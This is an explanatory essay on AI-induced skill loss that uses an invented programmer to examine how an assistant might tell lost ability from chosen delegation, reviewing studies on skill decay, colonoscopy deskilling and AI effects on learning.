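# AI-Induced Skill Loss and an Assistant's Model of What People Can Do

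## The question and the ideas it rests on

AI-induced skill loss is a decline in what people can do on their own after they hand part of their work to an AI system. People who delegate a task practise it less, and unpractised skills tend to fade. People may want a lost skill back. Skill loss is also a problem for the assistant, because it relies on an estimate of its user's abilities and its own help keeps changing what the user can do.

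Mara, an invented programmer, fixed 80% of a certain class of bugs alone before she had an AI assistant. For a year she delegated them, handing the assistant both the task and the thinking in it. Then, during an outage, she fixed 50% on her own. The bugs were about as hard as before, and there were enough of them that bad luck does not explain the gap. When the service returns, the assistant has the two success rates, 0.80 and 0.50, and a year of logs in which Mara hardly fixes a bug. What should it conclude about her?

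### Why the assistant needs an estimate at all

Nearly every choice about how to help Mara depends on what she can do. The assistant has to decide whether to explain a fix or just apply it, whether to leave the last step to her, and how strongly to warn her before a risky command. It bases such choices on a capability model, which is its estimate of what a person can do with and without help.

Much of the research on assistance has focused on what the person wants rather than what they can do. In this research, the assistant watches people's actions, keeps a list of goals they might have, and helps with the most likely one. It also needs a model of their capabilities, since Mara leaving a bug alone is a sign of indifference only if she could have fixed it. But a rough model is often enough if the assistant guesses the goal correctly.

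In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) proposed assisting people without guessing their goals. They rewarded an assistant for increasing a person's empowerment, which is how much the person can bring about by their own choices. They measured it by counting the distinguishable future states the person could reach. In their opening example, a robot controls four doors. Opening all four is no better than opening two, because one door is too small for the person and another leads to a place the person can already reach. The robot cannot work this out without information about the person's size.

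They also ran a simulation in which a person on a grid tries to reach a goal but cannot move the heavy blocks in the way. An agent can move the blocks but does not know the goal. When the person was boxed in at the centre, goal inference succeeded in every trial if the agent had two candidate goals and one was correct, in half the trials if every square was a candidate, and in 55% if the short list left out the true goal. The empowerment agent succeeded in every trial, but the person took more steps to reach the goal (4.8 on average, against 2.57 for goal inference at its best).

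The empowerment agent needed no model of the person's goals, but it depended entirely on a model of their capabilities, which was correct by definition in the simulation. Whatever the agent did, the person could step into any free neighbouring square and could not move a block. Mara's assistant has no such guarantee. If it aims to preserve her options, an error about her ability makes its estimate of those options wrong, even if it guesses her wishes correctly. If it overestimates her ability, it counts outcomes as within her reach when they are not, and if it underestimates her ability, it may do work that she could have done herself.

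Du and colleagues raised a related problem and left it open. The line between assisting people and solving their tasks for them is not well defined. For example, a robot can help someone down a blocked hallway by clearing the obstacles or by carrying the person. The difference may hardly matter for a single trip, but it matters a good deal over a year because a person who is always carried walks less.

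### Performance, ability and what stays in memory

The outage gave the assistant a measurement of Mara's unaided performance, meaning how well she did the task without the assistant on a given occasion. The assistant is trying to infer her ability, the hidden capacity that determines what she could do alone with full effort. Her performance may have fallen short of her ability because she was tired, short of time, or unwilling to work hard on a bug that the assistant would fix on Monday.

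Psychologists of learning have worked with a distinction of this kind for about a century. Soderstrom and Bjork (2015), in *Learning Versus Performance*, define learning as the relatively permanent change that supports later retention and transfer, and performance as the temporary fluctuation measurable during or just after practice. Their classic example is an experiment Tolman and Honzik published in 1930, in which rats explored a maze once a day for 17 days. One group found food at the end every time, and one group never did. A third group found none until day 11, and until then made as many errors as the group that never found any. Once the food appeared, the third group's errors dropped almost at once to the level of the group that always found food, because these rats had been learning the maze all along but had no reason to show it until then.

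Soderstrom and Bjork give a human example. A newcomer to a city rides the bus to work and learns the route, but nobody can tell until the newcomer has to drive it. Mara may be a little like the bus rider. If she read the assistant's patches during the year, she may have learned things that no log records.

The opposite also happens. Practising one thing repeatedly usually improves performance during the session, but spreading the practice out usually does more for retention. Learners tend to mistake the quick gains for lasting ones. Mara's opinion of her own skill is therefore weak evidence, particularly if she formed it while the assistant was making the work easier.

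The review explains such results with the new theory of disuse, which Robert and Elizabeth Bjork proposed in 1992. In this theory, every memory, including memory for procedures, has two strengths. Storage strength is how firmly the memory is tied to the other things a person knows. Retrieval strength is how easily the person can recall it now, given the cues at hand. Only retrieval strength shows in current performance, but when storage strength is high, retrieval strength falls more slowly and recovers faster with practice. The theory also assumes that storage strength, once built up, never falls, whereas Thorndike's 1914 law of disuse held that unused memories decay and can disappear. This assumption is hard to test because a memory that nobody can retrieve looks the same as one that is gone.

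If the theory is roughly right, Mara's ability, meaning what she could do alone today if she tried her hardest, may have fallen to about 0.50 while she still has most of her knowledge about these bugs. Two programmers with her score could then need very different amounts of practice to get back to 0.80.

The evidence that people quickly regain disused skills is old and fairly consistent. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) describes experiments that early psychologists ran on themselves and a few colleagues. One of them, Swift, practised typewriting for 50 days, stopped for two years and 35 days, and then retrained over 11 days. Another tested how fast he could recover his typing after 25 years and again after 50, when he was over 80. The subjects typically could not match their old level at first, but they relearned the skill in less time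 than they had taken to learn it.

MITRE (2021), in a review of research on skill retention, reports a much larger experiment with 538 male undergraduates. Those with more original training needed proportionately fewer trials to regain their former level, but the extra training had less effect on performance itself. In a companion experiment on a tracking task, students with one hour of practice scored about the same after two years as those with eight. Typing and tracking are very different from debugging, so we can't use these studies to predict how long Mara would take to recover. But they do make it risky to treat a low score after a long gap as a measure of how much skill remains.

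### How much people lose without practice

Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, pooled 189 results from studies that trained and tested people, then tested them again after a gap without practice. They expressed the loss as d, the change in the average score divided by the spread of scores between people. They reported that d was close to zero on the day of training and about −1.4 after more than a year. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of −1.4 puts the average person after the gap at about the 8th percentile of the scores people had just after training. Converting d into a percentage of bugs fixed would also require knowing how widely programmers differ.

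The figure for a year has little evidence behind it. Only three results covered gaps of more than a year, and the paper's breakdown by interval puts those at about −1.27. The loss also doesn't grow steadily with time. It is −1.52 for gaps of one to two weeks and −0.65 for gaps of one to three months, probably because studies with different gaps also used different tasks. Laboratory studies supplied 88% of the results. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training* (Wang, 2010) included only training relevant to organisations and found a smaller loss, −0.38 over 111 effects, with no clear linear relation between the loss and the length of the gap. None of those gaps exceeded 180 days.

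*Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel and Ackerman, 2025), the largest analysis, collected 1,344 effects from 457 reports and estimated skill loss month by month. Accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations a month and speed by 0.06. People had lost half of what they had gained from training after about 6.5 months where the studies measured accuracy, 13 months where they measured speed, and 11 months where they measured a mixture. Mara's assistant can't simply use these numbers, because they cover only skills with a motor component, and fixing bugs is nearly all thought.

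That difference could increase or reduce the loss. Arthur and colleagues found more loss on cognitive tasks than on physical ones (−1.15 versus −0.75), which suggests that a programmer might lose more than a typist. But in Tatel's analysis, people tended to retain complex tasks better than simple ones, and real-world tasks better than laboratory ones. He also found that occasional chances to perform slowed the loss of accuracy. If Mara read some patches and occasionally corrected one, her year of delegation was probably not a year of complete disuse. A substantial loss of ability after such a year would not be surprising, but the research does not support a precise forecast such as 0.50.

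Two further findings affect how much can be concluded from the outage score. In the 1998 analysis, the factor that made the most difference was whether the later test took place under the same conditions as the original. The average loss was −0.94 when it did and −2.07 when it did not, although the larger figure comes from only four results. During the outage Mara was working without the tool she had arranged her whole year around, so the change in conditions may explain some of the 30 points she lost. Tatel and Ackerman also warn that retention tests partly measure relearning, because people improve during the test. If Mara fixed three of her first ten bugs and seven of her last ten, her average of 50% would overstate her skill at the start of the outage and understate it at the end.

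### Losing a skill and never having had it

Skill atrophy is the loss of an ability a person already had, through lack of practice. The nearest term in the research literature, skill decay, is looser. Arthur and colleagues (2025) define it as "observed decrements in acquired skills (or knowledge) after a period of nonuse". This definition is based on performance, so a drop counts as decay even if the person was only tired on the day of the test.

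Failure to acquire differs from loss in that the ability never formed, because the assistant did the work that would have taught it. A colleague who joined Mara's team in the month the assistant arrived might also fix 50% in the outage. He would have the same score as Mara but would have lost nothing. On the Bjorks' account, he has little storage strength to draw on, so he would be learning for the first time what she would be relearning, and would take longer. The decay figures do not apply to him either, since each compares a score before the gap with one after it. Arthur and colleagues remark that retention becomes a moot issue where trainees acquired little or nothing to begin with.

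One person can both lose old skills and fail to learn new ones. If the team moved its code to a new framework in the spring and the assistant handled everything that broke, then Mara had never learned some of what she could not do in the outage. Her earlier score also doesn't show how long she had taken to reach it. Arthur and colleagues cite a 1979 study by Bahrick in which people with previous training retained a skill better than others, although everyone had reached the same proficiency by the end of the course. Someone who reached 0.80 after ten years of programming would probably retain more of the skill than someone who got there in six months. None of these studies was designed to test how an AI assistant affects its users, so experiments on AI users are needed to determine whether AI use mostly produces atrophy or mostly prevents learning.

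### Three readings of the same drop

The assistant might interpret the fall in Mara's score without help, from 0.80 to 0.50, in three ways. The decline reading is that Mara can do less than she could before, and the assistant should help make up the difference. The delegation reading is that she chose to stop doing this work herself and was willing to accept a lower score. The harm reading is that the way the assistant helped was one cause of her being worse off, and that either the people who built it or those who gave it to her to use owe her a remedy.

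These explanations answer different questions, so they aren't rivals to be judged by which fits the data best. Decline is a claim about what changed in Mara, delegation about whether she chose it, and harm about responsibility. A claim of harm also needs a baseline, an alternative course of events in which she would have been better off.

All three can be true together. Suppose Mara knew at the start that she would get rusty and thought the saved hours were worth it. Suppose also that she did get rusty, so that even on a good day with full effort she would now fix only 55%, and that the assistant always delivered finished patches without explanation, when a few lines with each would have taken her almost no time and kept her at 70%. Then her ability declined, she chose to delegate, and the assistant also did her some harm, because she had agreed only to the rust that came with saving time,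 and explanations would have prevented the rest.

Delegation, skill loss and choice also do not always occur together. If Mara fixed the urgent half of the bugs and left the rest for the assistant's return, she delegated but may not have lost any skill. If her manager ordered the team to send every bug through the assistant, she may have lost skill without choosing anything. If she wrote that she was glad to hand over the work, her message would be good evidence of choice, but the assistant could not tell from it whether she can still fix the bugs, or whether she knew when she wrote it how much skill she stood to lose.

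## What studies show about unaided performance after AI use

Only a few studies have measured how people perform without AI after using it, and nearly all appeared in 2025 or 2026. Several found lower scores, which can reflect skill atrophy, failure to acquire the skill, or less effort. Researchers rarely designed these studies to tell the three apart, but looking at who took part, how long they used the AI, and what counted as a failure often helps.

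### Experienced doctors in Poland

The best-known evidence that experts lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor (an endoscopist) uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The standard measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI systems can now mark likely growths on the video.

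Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021 as part of a trial. After that, the date determined whether endoscopists used the AI. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced and the three months after. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

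The endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or 21% in relative terms. After the researchers adjusted for patients' age, sex and reason for the examination, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy hardly changed (0.062 before, 0.063 after), but these are rare enough that the study could have missed a modest change.

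Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but a before-and-after comparison can't separate the AI's effect from the effects of anything else that changed at the same time. On 1 January 2022, within weeks of the AI's arrival, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme. The centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. The patients examined without AI in the later period were somewhat younger (a median of 59 years, against 62), and more of them were men (45%, against 38%). Age matters a lot here, because doctors found adenomas in 36% of patients aged 60 or over and in only 15% of younger ones.

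Budzyń and colleagues point out that having more men should have raised the detection rate, and they adjusted for both age and sex. But the age adjustment only separated patients above and below 60, and the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients. In a published critique, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Zhou (2025) concluded that differences between the two groups of patients probably remained after the adjustment. She also noted that Budzyń and colleagues' paper doesn't make clear whether all the later patients were randomly assigned to colonoscopy without AI, and that it has no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect how much they find. A later review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, adds season as a possible explanation, since one period ran from autumn into early winter and the other through the winter.

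Another of the study's results makes it more plausible that the patients had changed. On days when the AI was on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of 734 patients, compared with 22.4% without it in the same months and 28.4% before it was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues took this as a sign that unaided work had declined, and suggested that trials of AI may overstate its benefit because the skills of doctors in the comparison group have declined too. But detection would also have fallen on both kinds of day if the later patients had fewer adenomas. The study's data don't show which explanation is right.

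The fall was also uneven. The rate for the five women endoscopists fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. The women performed about a quarter of the colonoscopies but accounted for roughly two thirds of the overall fall. Rates also fell most at the two centres where they had started highest. Budzyń and colleagues mention regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually high result to be followed by a more ordinary one. This could explain why rates fell more at some centres than at others, but it does not easily explain why they fell at all four.

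Even if the AI caused the decline, it is doubtful that the doctors lost skill through lack of practice, because they still did nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI. Three months of partial disuse is also very little for a skill that people have exercised for decades. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors had become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when working without AI. They cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which people's eyes moved less across the screen when an AI was marking growths. A doctor who is used to waiting for the AI to mark growths may find fewer without it, even if they can still recognise an adenoma.

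The journal printed several letters in response. One of them, also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, proposed the term "skill reallocation" (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025). It argued that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and attend more to others, such as exposing more of the bowel wall. The letter saw no harm in this as long as hospitals preserve the human skills needed when the AI fails or misleads. This is close to the delegation reading of Mara's score, though nobody measured whether the Polish doctors had become better at anything else. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori called their work hypothesis-generating and asked for trials to establish whether the effect is real.

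### The same question in Norway and Japan

The closest thing to a replication, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), did not find the effect. The study followed 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, a measure that needs no laboratory analysis.

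The six experienced doctors found such a polyp in 28.3% of colonoscopies before using the AI, 26.7% while using it, and 27.2% after it was removed. Three of them had lower rates after using the AI than before, and three had higher rates. The seven less experienced doctors' rate was 31.9% before the AI, 39.5% with it, and 36.3% after it was removed. After adjustment for differences between patients, their rate after using the AI was not detectably different from their rate before.

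For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI period were 0.93 times the odds before it (95% interval 0.76 to 1.12), compared with 0.69 in the Polish study. A loss that large looks unlikely in Norway, but a smaller one is possible, and the two studies used different measures. The experienced doctors may also have had little to lose when the AI was removed, because it never improved their results and they may have paid little attention to it. Every doctor went through the phases in the same order over many months, so ordinary improvement could have hidden some loss, particularly among the less experienced doctors, a few of whom performed only 14 to 25 colonoscopies in the last phase.

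Pedersen and colleagues suggest how both results could be right. When their unaided work got worse, the Polish doctors were still using the AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The effect might therefore fade once doctors stop using the AI. That would fit either a lapse of attention or a lost skill that came back quickly with practice.

A Japanese study makes this explanation less convincing. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed endoscopists for three years at one centre with AI in half of its examination rooms. Like the Polish doctors, these doctors alternated between working with and without AI. Their detection rate without AI did not decline in 4,712 matched colonoscopies. Doctors who had detected adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the AI arrived continued to improve without it,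 while the others stayed about the same.

The Japanese study also has weaknesses. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, welcomes the result but notes that the research team included developers of the AI system. Doctors also found invasive cancer in 1.8% of the patients examined without AI and in 0.7% of those examined with it. In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences between patients that their matching had not captured. If the patients examined without AI had more disease to find, the doctors' unaided performance would look better than it was.

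One study of experienced endoscopists found a clear drop in unaided performance and two did not. None of these studies randomly assigned which doctors would use the AI. The Polish result is worth taking seriously as a warning, but it does not establish that experts lose skill after a few months of AI use, and it is even weaker evidence of how much they lose.

### Accountants after ten years of software

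Mara delegated for longer than the Polish doctors did and practised far less. A 2018 study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila, an information-systems researcher, and his team may be a closer match for her year. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes the study, in which accountants had relied on an automated accounting system, which did not use AI, for more than a decade. When they lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

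This is the most straightforward case of atrophy among the studies here. The accountants had used the software for years, it did the work every time, and they could no longer do routine parts of their own job. A lapse of attention is unlikely to explain that. But a study of one group of accountants can't show how common such losses are, and it describes what they had forgotten without giving a rate that could be compared with Mara's 30 points. Ten years is also long enough for a workforce to turn over, and anyone who joined after the system arrived may never have learned to do the tasks by hand.

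### Engineers learning something new

The clearest experiment on failing to acquire a skill, rather than losing one, is Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They gave software developers a task with a programming library (a package of ready-made code) that was new to them. According to Scientific American, all 52 participants could search the web and read instructions, and the researchers prompted half of them to use an AI assistant as well. Everyone then took a quiz on what they had learned. The AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%.

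That 17-point difference is about a quarter of the other group's score. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), which draws on the experiment, reports the effect as 0.74 standard deviations. If the AI had no effect, there would be a 1% chance of a difference at least that large. The AI users did particularly badly on questions about finding errors in code, the skill that Mara's outage tested. On average, they also did not finish significantly faster than the other group.

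Shen and Tamkin assigned the AI at random, so their study, unlike the Polish one, can support the causal claim that being assigned to use AI lowered these developers' quiz scores. Atrophy cannot explain the lower scores, because the library was new to the developers. It is unclear whether the result would last, since they took the quiz right after the task and the gap could grow or shrink over the following weeks. The quiz also tested knowledge of the library, which is related to but not the same as being able to program with it unaided.

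The developers behind this average used the AI in very different ways. Shen and Tamkin identified six patterns of use. In three of them, the developers stayed mentally engaged and learned about as much as one would hope. Those who delegated the coding completely were somewhat faster but learned less. The developers chose these patterns themselves, as *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out, so the comparison can't establish that the way people use an assistant decides whether they learn. More curious or more able developers may have been more likely to engage, and they might have done better on the quiz whatever the assistant did.

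The same review describes an experiment with the opposite result. Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave some of 211 participants access to an assistant, then tested everyone without it, under supervision. Access raised unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gains were largest among people who had asked the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had used it to generate text lost their gains when they no longer had access. The review also covers an experiment with 117 participants in which Fan and colleagues (2025) found that ChatGPT improved essays but had no detectable effect on how much people learned.

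The effect of AI use on learning therefore varies, even in randomised experiments, with the material, the assistant and how people use it. Researchers are extending the work to other material, such as the logic puzzles in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026). For Mara, the experiment by Shen and Tamkin is relevant mostly to bugs in code she first encountered during the year, and has little bearing on bugs she already knew how to fix.

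### Ten minutes of help with fractions

People may also score lower because they give up sooner. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 participants from an online research platform. Each session took about 13 to 15 minutes. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on how many they got right, so skipping is a reasonable sign that someone did not want to make the effort.

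In Experiment 1, 354 people worked on 15 fraction problems. The AI group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The researchers had given it the solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. The AI group solved 57% of these and skipped 20%. The control group, which had worked alone throughout, solved 74% and skipped 11%.

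This gap is probably too large. To make sure that everyone could do basic fractions, Liu and colleagues removed people who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. But people in the AI group who could not do fractions could pass this check by copying the AI's answers. After all exclusions, including a check on attention, the control group had lost 43 of its 163 members and the AI group only 6 of its 191. If the AI group had lost the same proportion, about 44 more people would have been excluded. If those 44 had solved none of the last three problems, the rest of the AI group would have solved about 75%, as good as the control group. That assumption is extreme, but it shows that the flawed check alone could in principle account for the whole difference. Liu and colleagues point out this problem and designed the next experiment to remove it.

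Experiment 2 is more reliable than Experiment 1. The researchers tested all 667 participants on three easy problems before the AI appeared and used the results to decide whom to exclude. The two groups then lost similar proportions of participants, 11.7% and 12.9%. The control group also had a sidebar, showing solutions they had already seen, so that both groups would have something removed from the screen before the final problems. The AI group solved 71% of the final problems and the control group 77%. This difference, 0.20 standard deviations, is about a third of the one in Experiment 1. If the AI had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. The skip rates were 10% and 7%, respectively, which was not a statistically significant difference.

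Experiment 3 replaced fractions with reading questions from practice materials for the SAT, an American university admissions test. The 201 participants read short texts and answered questions about them. The AI group could use the AI for five questions, then answered three more alone. On those three, the AI group got 76% right and skipped 8%, while the control group got 89% right and skipped 1%. In this experiment, the researchers also counted answers given in under five seconds as skips, since nobody could have read the text in that time.

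A skipped problem counts as unsolved, so the solve rates depend on both how often people tried and how often they succeeded when they did. Since everyone faced three final problems, dividing the share solved by the share attempted gives the success rate on attempted problems. The table shows this rate, with a separate entry for participants in Experiment 2 who used the AI mainly to get answers.

| Group | Solved | Skipped | Solved per problem attempted |
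|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, AI | 0.57 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| Experiment 1, control | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.83 |
| Experiment 2, AI | 0.71 | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| Experiment 2, control | 0.77 | 0.07 | 0.83 |
| Experiment 2, AI used for direct answers | 0.65 | 0.13 | 0.75 |
| Experiment 3, AI | 0.76 | 0.08 | 0.83 |
| Experiment 3, control | 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.90 |

In Experiment 2, the gap shrinks from 6 points to about 4 if we count only attempted problems. If the AI group had attempted as many problems as the control group and kept the same success rate on attempted problems, it would have solved about 73%, closing roughly two fifths of the gap. The proportion is similar in the other two experiments. These figures are rough because the published rates have only two decimal places, but giving up seems to explain a substantial part of the difference, though not all of it.

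The rest is not necessarily a loss of ability. People probably skip problems they expect to get wrong, which raises the success rate on the problems they attempt, and raises it more in the group that skips more. In that case, the gap in ability between the two groups is wider than the last column suggests. But people can also attempt a problem carelessly, and the data don't distinguish a careless wrong answer from a wrong answer given after real effort. This would make the gap in ability narrower.

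Any remaining effect is more plausibly due to a difference in practice than to atrophy, since people don't forget how to do fractions in ten minutes. The control group had just warmed up on 11 or 12 similar problems, seeing the correct solution whenever they made a mistake, while many in the AI group had copied answers. This is closer to a failure to acquire skill, on a very small scale, combined with reduced effort. An earlier trial in school mathematics, which Liu and colleagues cite, also found worse unaided performance after practice with GPT-4.

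In Experiment 2, the 61% of the AI group who said they used the AI for direct answers did worst. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who asked for hints or clarifications. Since the groups had done about equally well on the initial test, Liu and colleagues suggest that AI use mainly harms the unaided performance of people who ask for solutions, though they warn that the difference may not be causal.

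There is good reason for that warning. The 12% of the AI group who said they had not used the assistant solved 89% of the final problems, 12 points more than the control group, although both had practised alone. Most of that advantage presumably reflects the kind of person who turns down ready-made answers, because little else separated them from the control group. The people who asked for direct answers scored 12 points below the control group. Differences between people can evidently produce gaps of this size, and three easy questions at the start were not enough to detect them.

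The distinction between failing and giving up also applies to Mara. If she abandoned 20 of every 100 bugs in the outage and fixed 50 of the other 80, she fixed about 63% of the bugs she kept working on. But the participants' rate of giving up is a poor guide to hers, because she is a professional with deadlines, while they were earning a few dollars and had nothing at stake in the answers.

### What nobody has measured

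All three experiments by Liu and colleagues ended minutes after the AI was removed, so it is unknown whether the participants would have done worse the next day. Contractor and Reyes followed up after a week. The colonoscopy studies lasted from six months to more than three years, but the doctors kept doing the task throughout. No experiment has followed people who delegated nearly all of a familiar task for a year, as Mara did, and then had to do it alone.

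No one has measured how quickly people recover, either. After a drop, researchers could let people practise without AI and count how many attempts they need to reach their old level. This would help distinguish lost skill from a lost habit of trying, because regaining a skill takes at least some practice, while someone who is only out of the habit might recover almost immediately. The Norwegian study came closest, since its doctors went back to working without AI for a long period, but as a group they had no clear loss to recover from.

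The biggest gap in the evidence concerns experts. Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned professional developers to use AI, but the developers were learning something new. Budzyń and colleagues studied a skill that doctors already had, but they had no comparable group working without AI over the same months. A better trial would randomly assign some experienced people to delegate a familiar task for several months, and test everyone without AI at the start, at the end and after a period of practice. Budzyń and colleagues have called for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor would spend time both with and without AI. Until someone runs a trial like these, an assistant that sees an expert's score fall from 0.80 to 0.50 has no reliable estimate of how much of that fall a year of delegation would usually cause.

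## Why lost ability and chosen delegation look alike

Mara's assistant has no reliable estimate of how much skill people usually lose after a year of delegation, so it has to rely on her own record. Apart from the outage, that record consists almost entirely of choices to hand bugs over. People delegate work they can't do well and work they don't enjoy, and either reason can produce the same record.

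### A simple model of delegation

Suppose Mara compares two ways of dealing with a bug. If she works alone, she fixes it with probability *s*. A fixed bug is worth *V* to her and the effort costs her *c*, so working alone is worth *sV* − *c* on average. The assistant fixes the bug with probability *a*, and its help has a price *f*, which could be a fee or the time she spends writing the request and checking the patch. Delegating is therefore worth *aV* − *f*, and she gains by delegating whenever

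(a − s)V + c − f > 0

Here (a − s)V is her gain from the assistant's higher success rate, and c − f is the effort she saves minus the price of the help.

Suppose the assistant fixes 90% of these bugs, a fixed bug is worth one unit of value, and the help is free, so that *a* = 0.9, *V* = 1 and *f* = 0. Imagine two versions of Mara. The able Mara can still fix 80% of the bugs but finds debugging so tedious that she would give up 0.3 units of value to avoid it. Her gain from delegating is 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4. The rusty Mara has lost the skill and fixes only 50%, but she doesn't mind the work, so her gain is 0.4 + 0 = 0.4.

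Both Maras delegate equally often. People aren't perfectly consistent, so economists usually assume that the chance of choosing an option rises smoothly with the gain from it. A common formula for the chance of delegating is 1/(1 + e^(−g/σ)), where *g* is the gain and σ is the amount of randomness in the person's choices. With σ = 0.1 and a gain of 0.4, each Mara delegates about 98% of her bugs. Changing σ changes that percentage equally for both.

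With these numbers, Mara would behave the same way for any *s* and *c* where *c* = *s* − 0.5, because the gain would still be 0.4. The effort cost can be negative, because some people like the work. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a study of what people want AI agents to do for them, notes that delegation may reduce the value people get from an activity even when the task is done well. If Mara had fallen to 40% but enjoyed debugging enough to make her effort cost −0.1, she would also delegate 98% of the time.

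Rawat and Rust (2026) survey methods for inferring preferences from choices in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and they state a general limit: choice frequencies reveal only the difference in value between options. Even if the assistant knew that delegating was worth exactly 0.9 to Mara, it could work out that debugging alone was worth 0.5 to her, but not whether that 0.5 was 0.8 − 0.3 or 0.5 − 0. The two calculations give the same result only while *V* stays at 1, so varying the stakes can distinguish them.

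Mara's 50% score during the outage suggests that she has lost skill, but she may instead have left some bugs for the assistant's return. If she was still able and skipped three of every eight bugs because they were tedious and could wait, then fixed 80% of the rest, she would also score 50%. The logs might show which bugs she skipped, but not whether she skipped them because she was bored or because she expected to fail.

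### What Mara believes about her own ability

Mara decides whether to delegate before she finds out whether she could have fixed the bug, so her choice depends on her own estimate of her success rate. This adds two more versions of Mara to the list.

| Version of Mara | Actual success rate | Believed success rate | Effort cost | Gain from delegating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Able, finds debugging tedious | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
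| Rusty and knows it | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Rusty without knowing it, finds debugging tedious | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Able but has lost confidence | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.40 |

Her choices therefore show, at best, her perceived ability. If her actual ability fell from 0.80 to 0.50 and she didn't notice, she would keep delegating as often as before, so a steady delegation rate is not evidence that she has kept her skill. A rising rate is not clear evidence of loss either, because a year of watching the assistant fix bugs in seconds might lower her confidence without affecting her actual ability.

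Errors of this kind seem to be common. According to *SCAN* (2026), a framework for deciding which tasks to give to AI, people who misjudge their own knowledge also misallocate tasks between themselves and the AI. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that people offloaded less of their thinking to AI assistants when they received feedback about their own thinking (metacognitive feedback). This fits the idea that people's view of themselves affects how much they delegate.

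The other quantities in the formula are also beliefs. In the experiments of *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants who believed more strongly that the AI would be right were much more likely to delegate decisions to it. When they saw new evidence of its accuracy, they revised their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as much as they should have under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence. People can also misjudge how much effort AI saves them. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports that they overestimate its benefits on simple tasks.

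These errors matter to an assistant that tries to infer from Mara's choices how she rates her own ability. Suppose it knows that she has no effort cost and that her gain from delegating is 0.4. If it uses its true success rate of 0.9, it will conclude that she estimates her own success rate at 0.50. But if Mara thinks the assistant never fails, her estimate is actually 0.60.

### How the assistant's help hides what it changes

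The assistant wouldn't have to guess if it regularly saw Mara work alone, but its own help keeps that from happening. Mara's decision to delegate depends on how capable she thinks she is and how much effort fixing a bug herself would take. The more she delegates, the fewer bugs she attempts alone. Each unaided attempt is both a small test of her ability and practice, so fewer attempts give the assistant less evidence of what she can do and give her less of the practice that builds her later ability.

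The assistant therefore has a double role. Whenever it fixes a bug for Mara, it removes an observation that would have shown what she can do, and it removes some of the practice that would have kept her able to do it. This makes its help a confound, a factor that makes one cause of an observation look like another. (If she then delegates more because she feels rusty, the process feeds on itself.)

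Delegation quickly reduces the evidence of what a person can do. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose Mara meets 50 of these bugs a month. Before she had the assistant, one month of her work was enough to tell a success rate of 0.80 from one of 0.50, since the standard error was 6 or 7 percentage points. Once she delegates 98% of the bugs, she attempts about one a month. The assistant could pool a year's attempts, but with only about a dozen, the standard error would still be 12 to 14 points. Her ability may also have changed during the year, so the average might not describe her at any particular time.

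The few bugs she attempts are unlikely to be typical. Suppose half of all the bugs are easy and half are hard, and she can fix 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. Her overall success rate would be 50%, but if she attempted only the easy ones, the assistant would see her succeed 90% of the time. The assistant could also underestimate her ability, for instance if she took over only the bugs it had already failed to fix.

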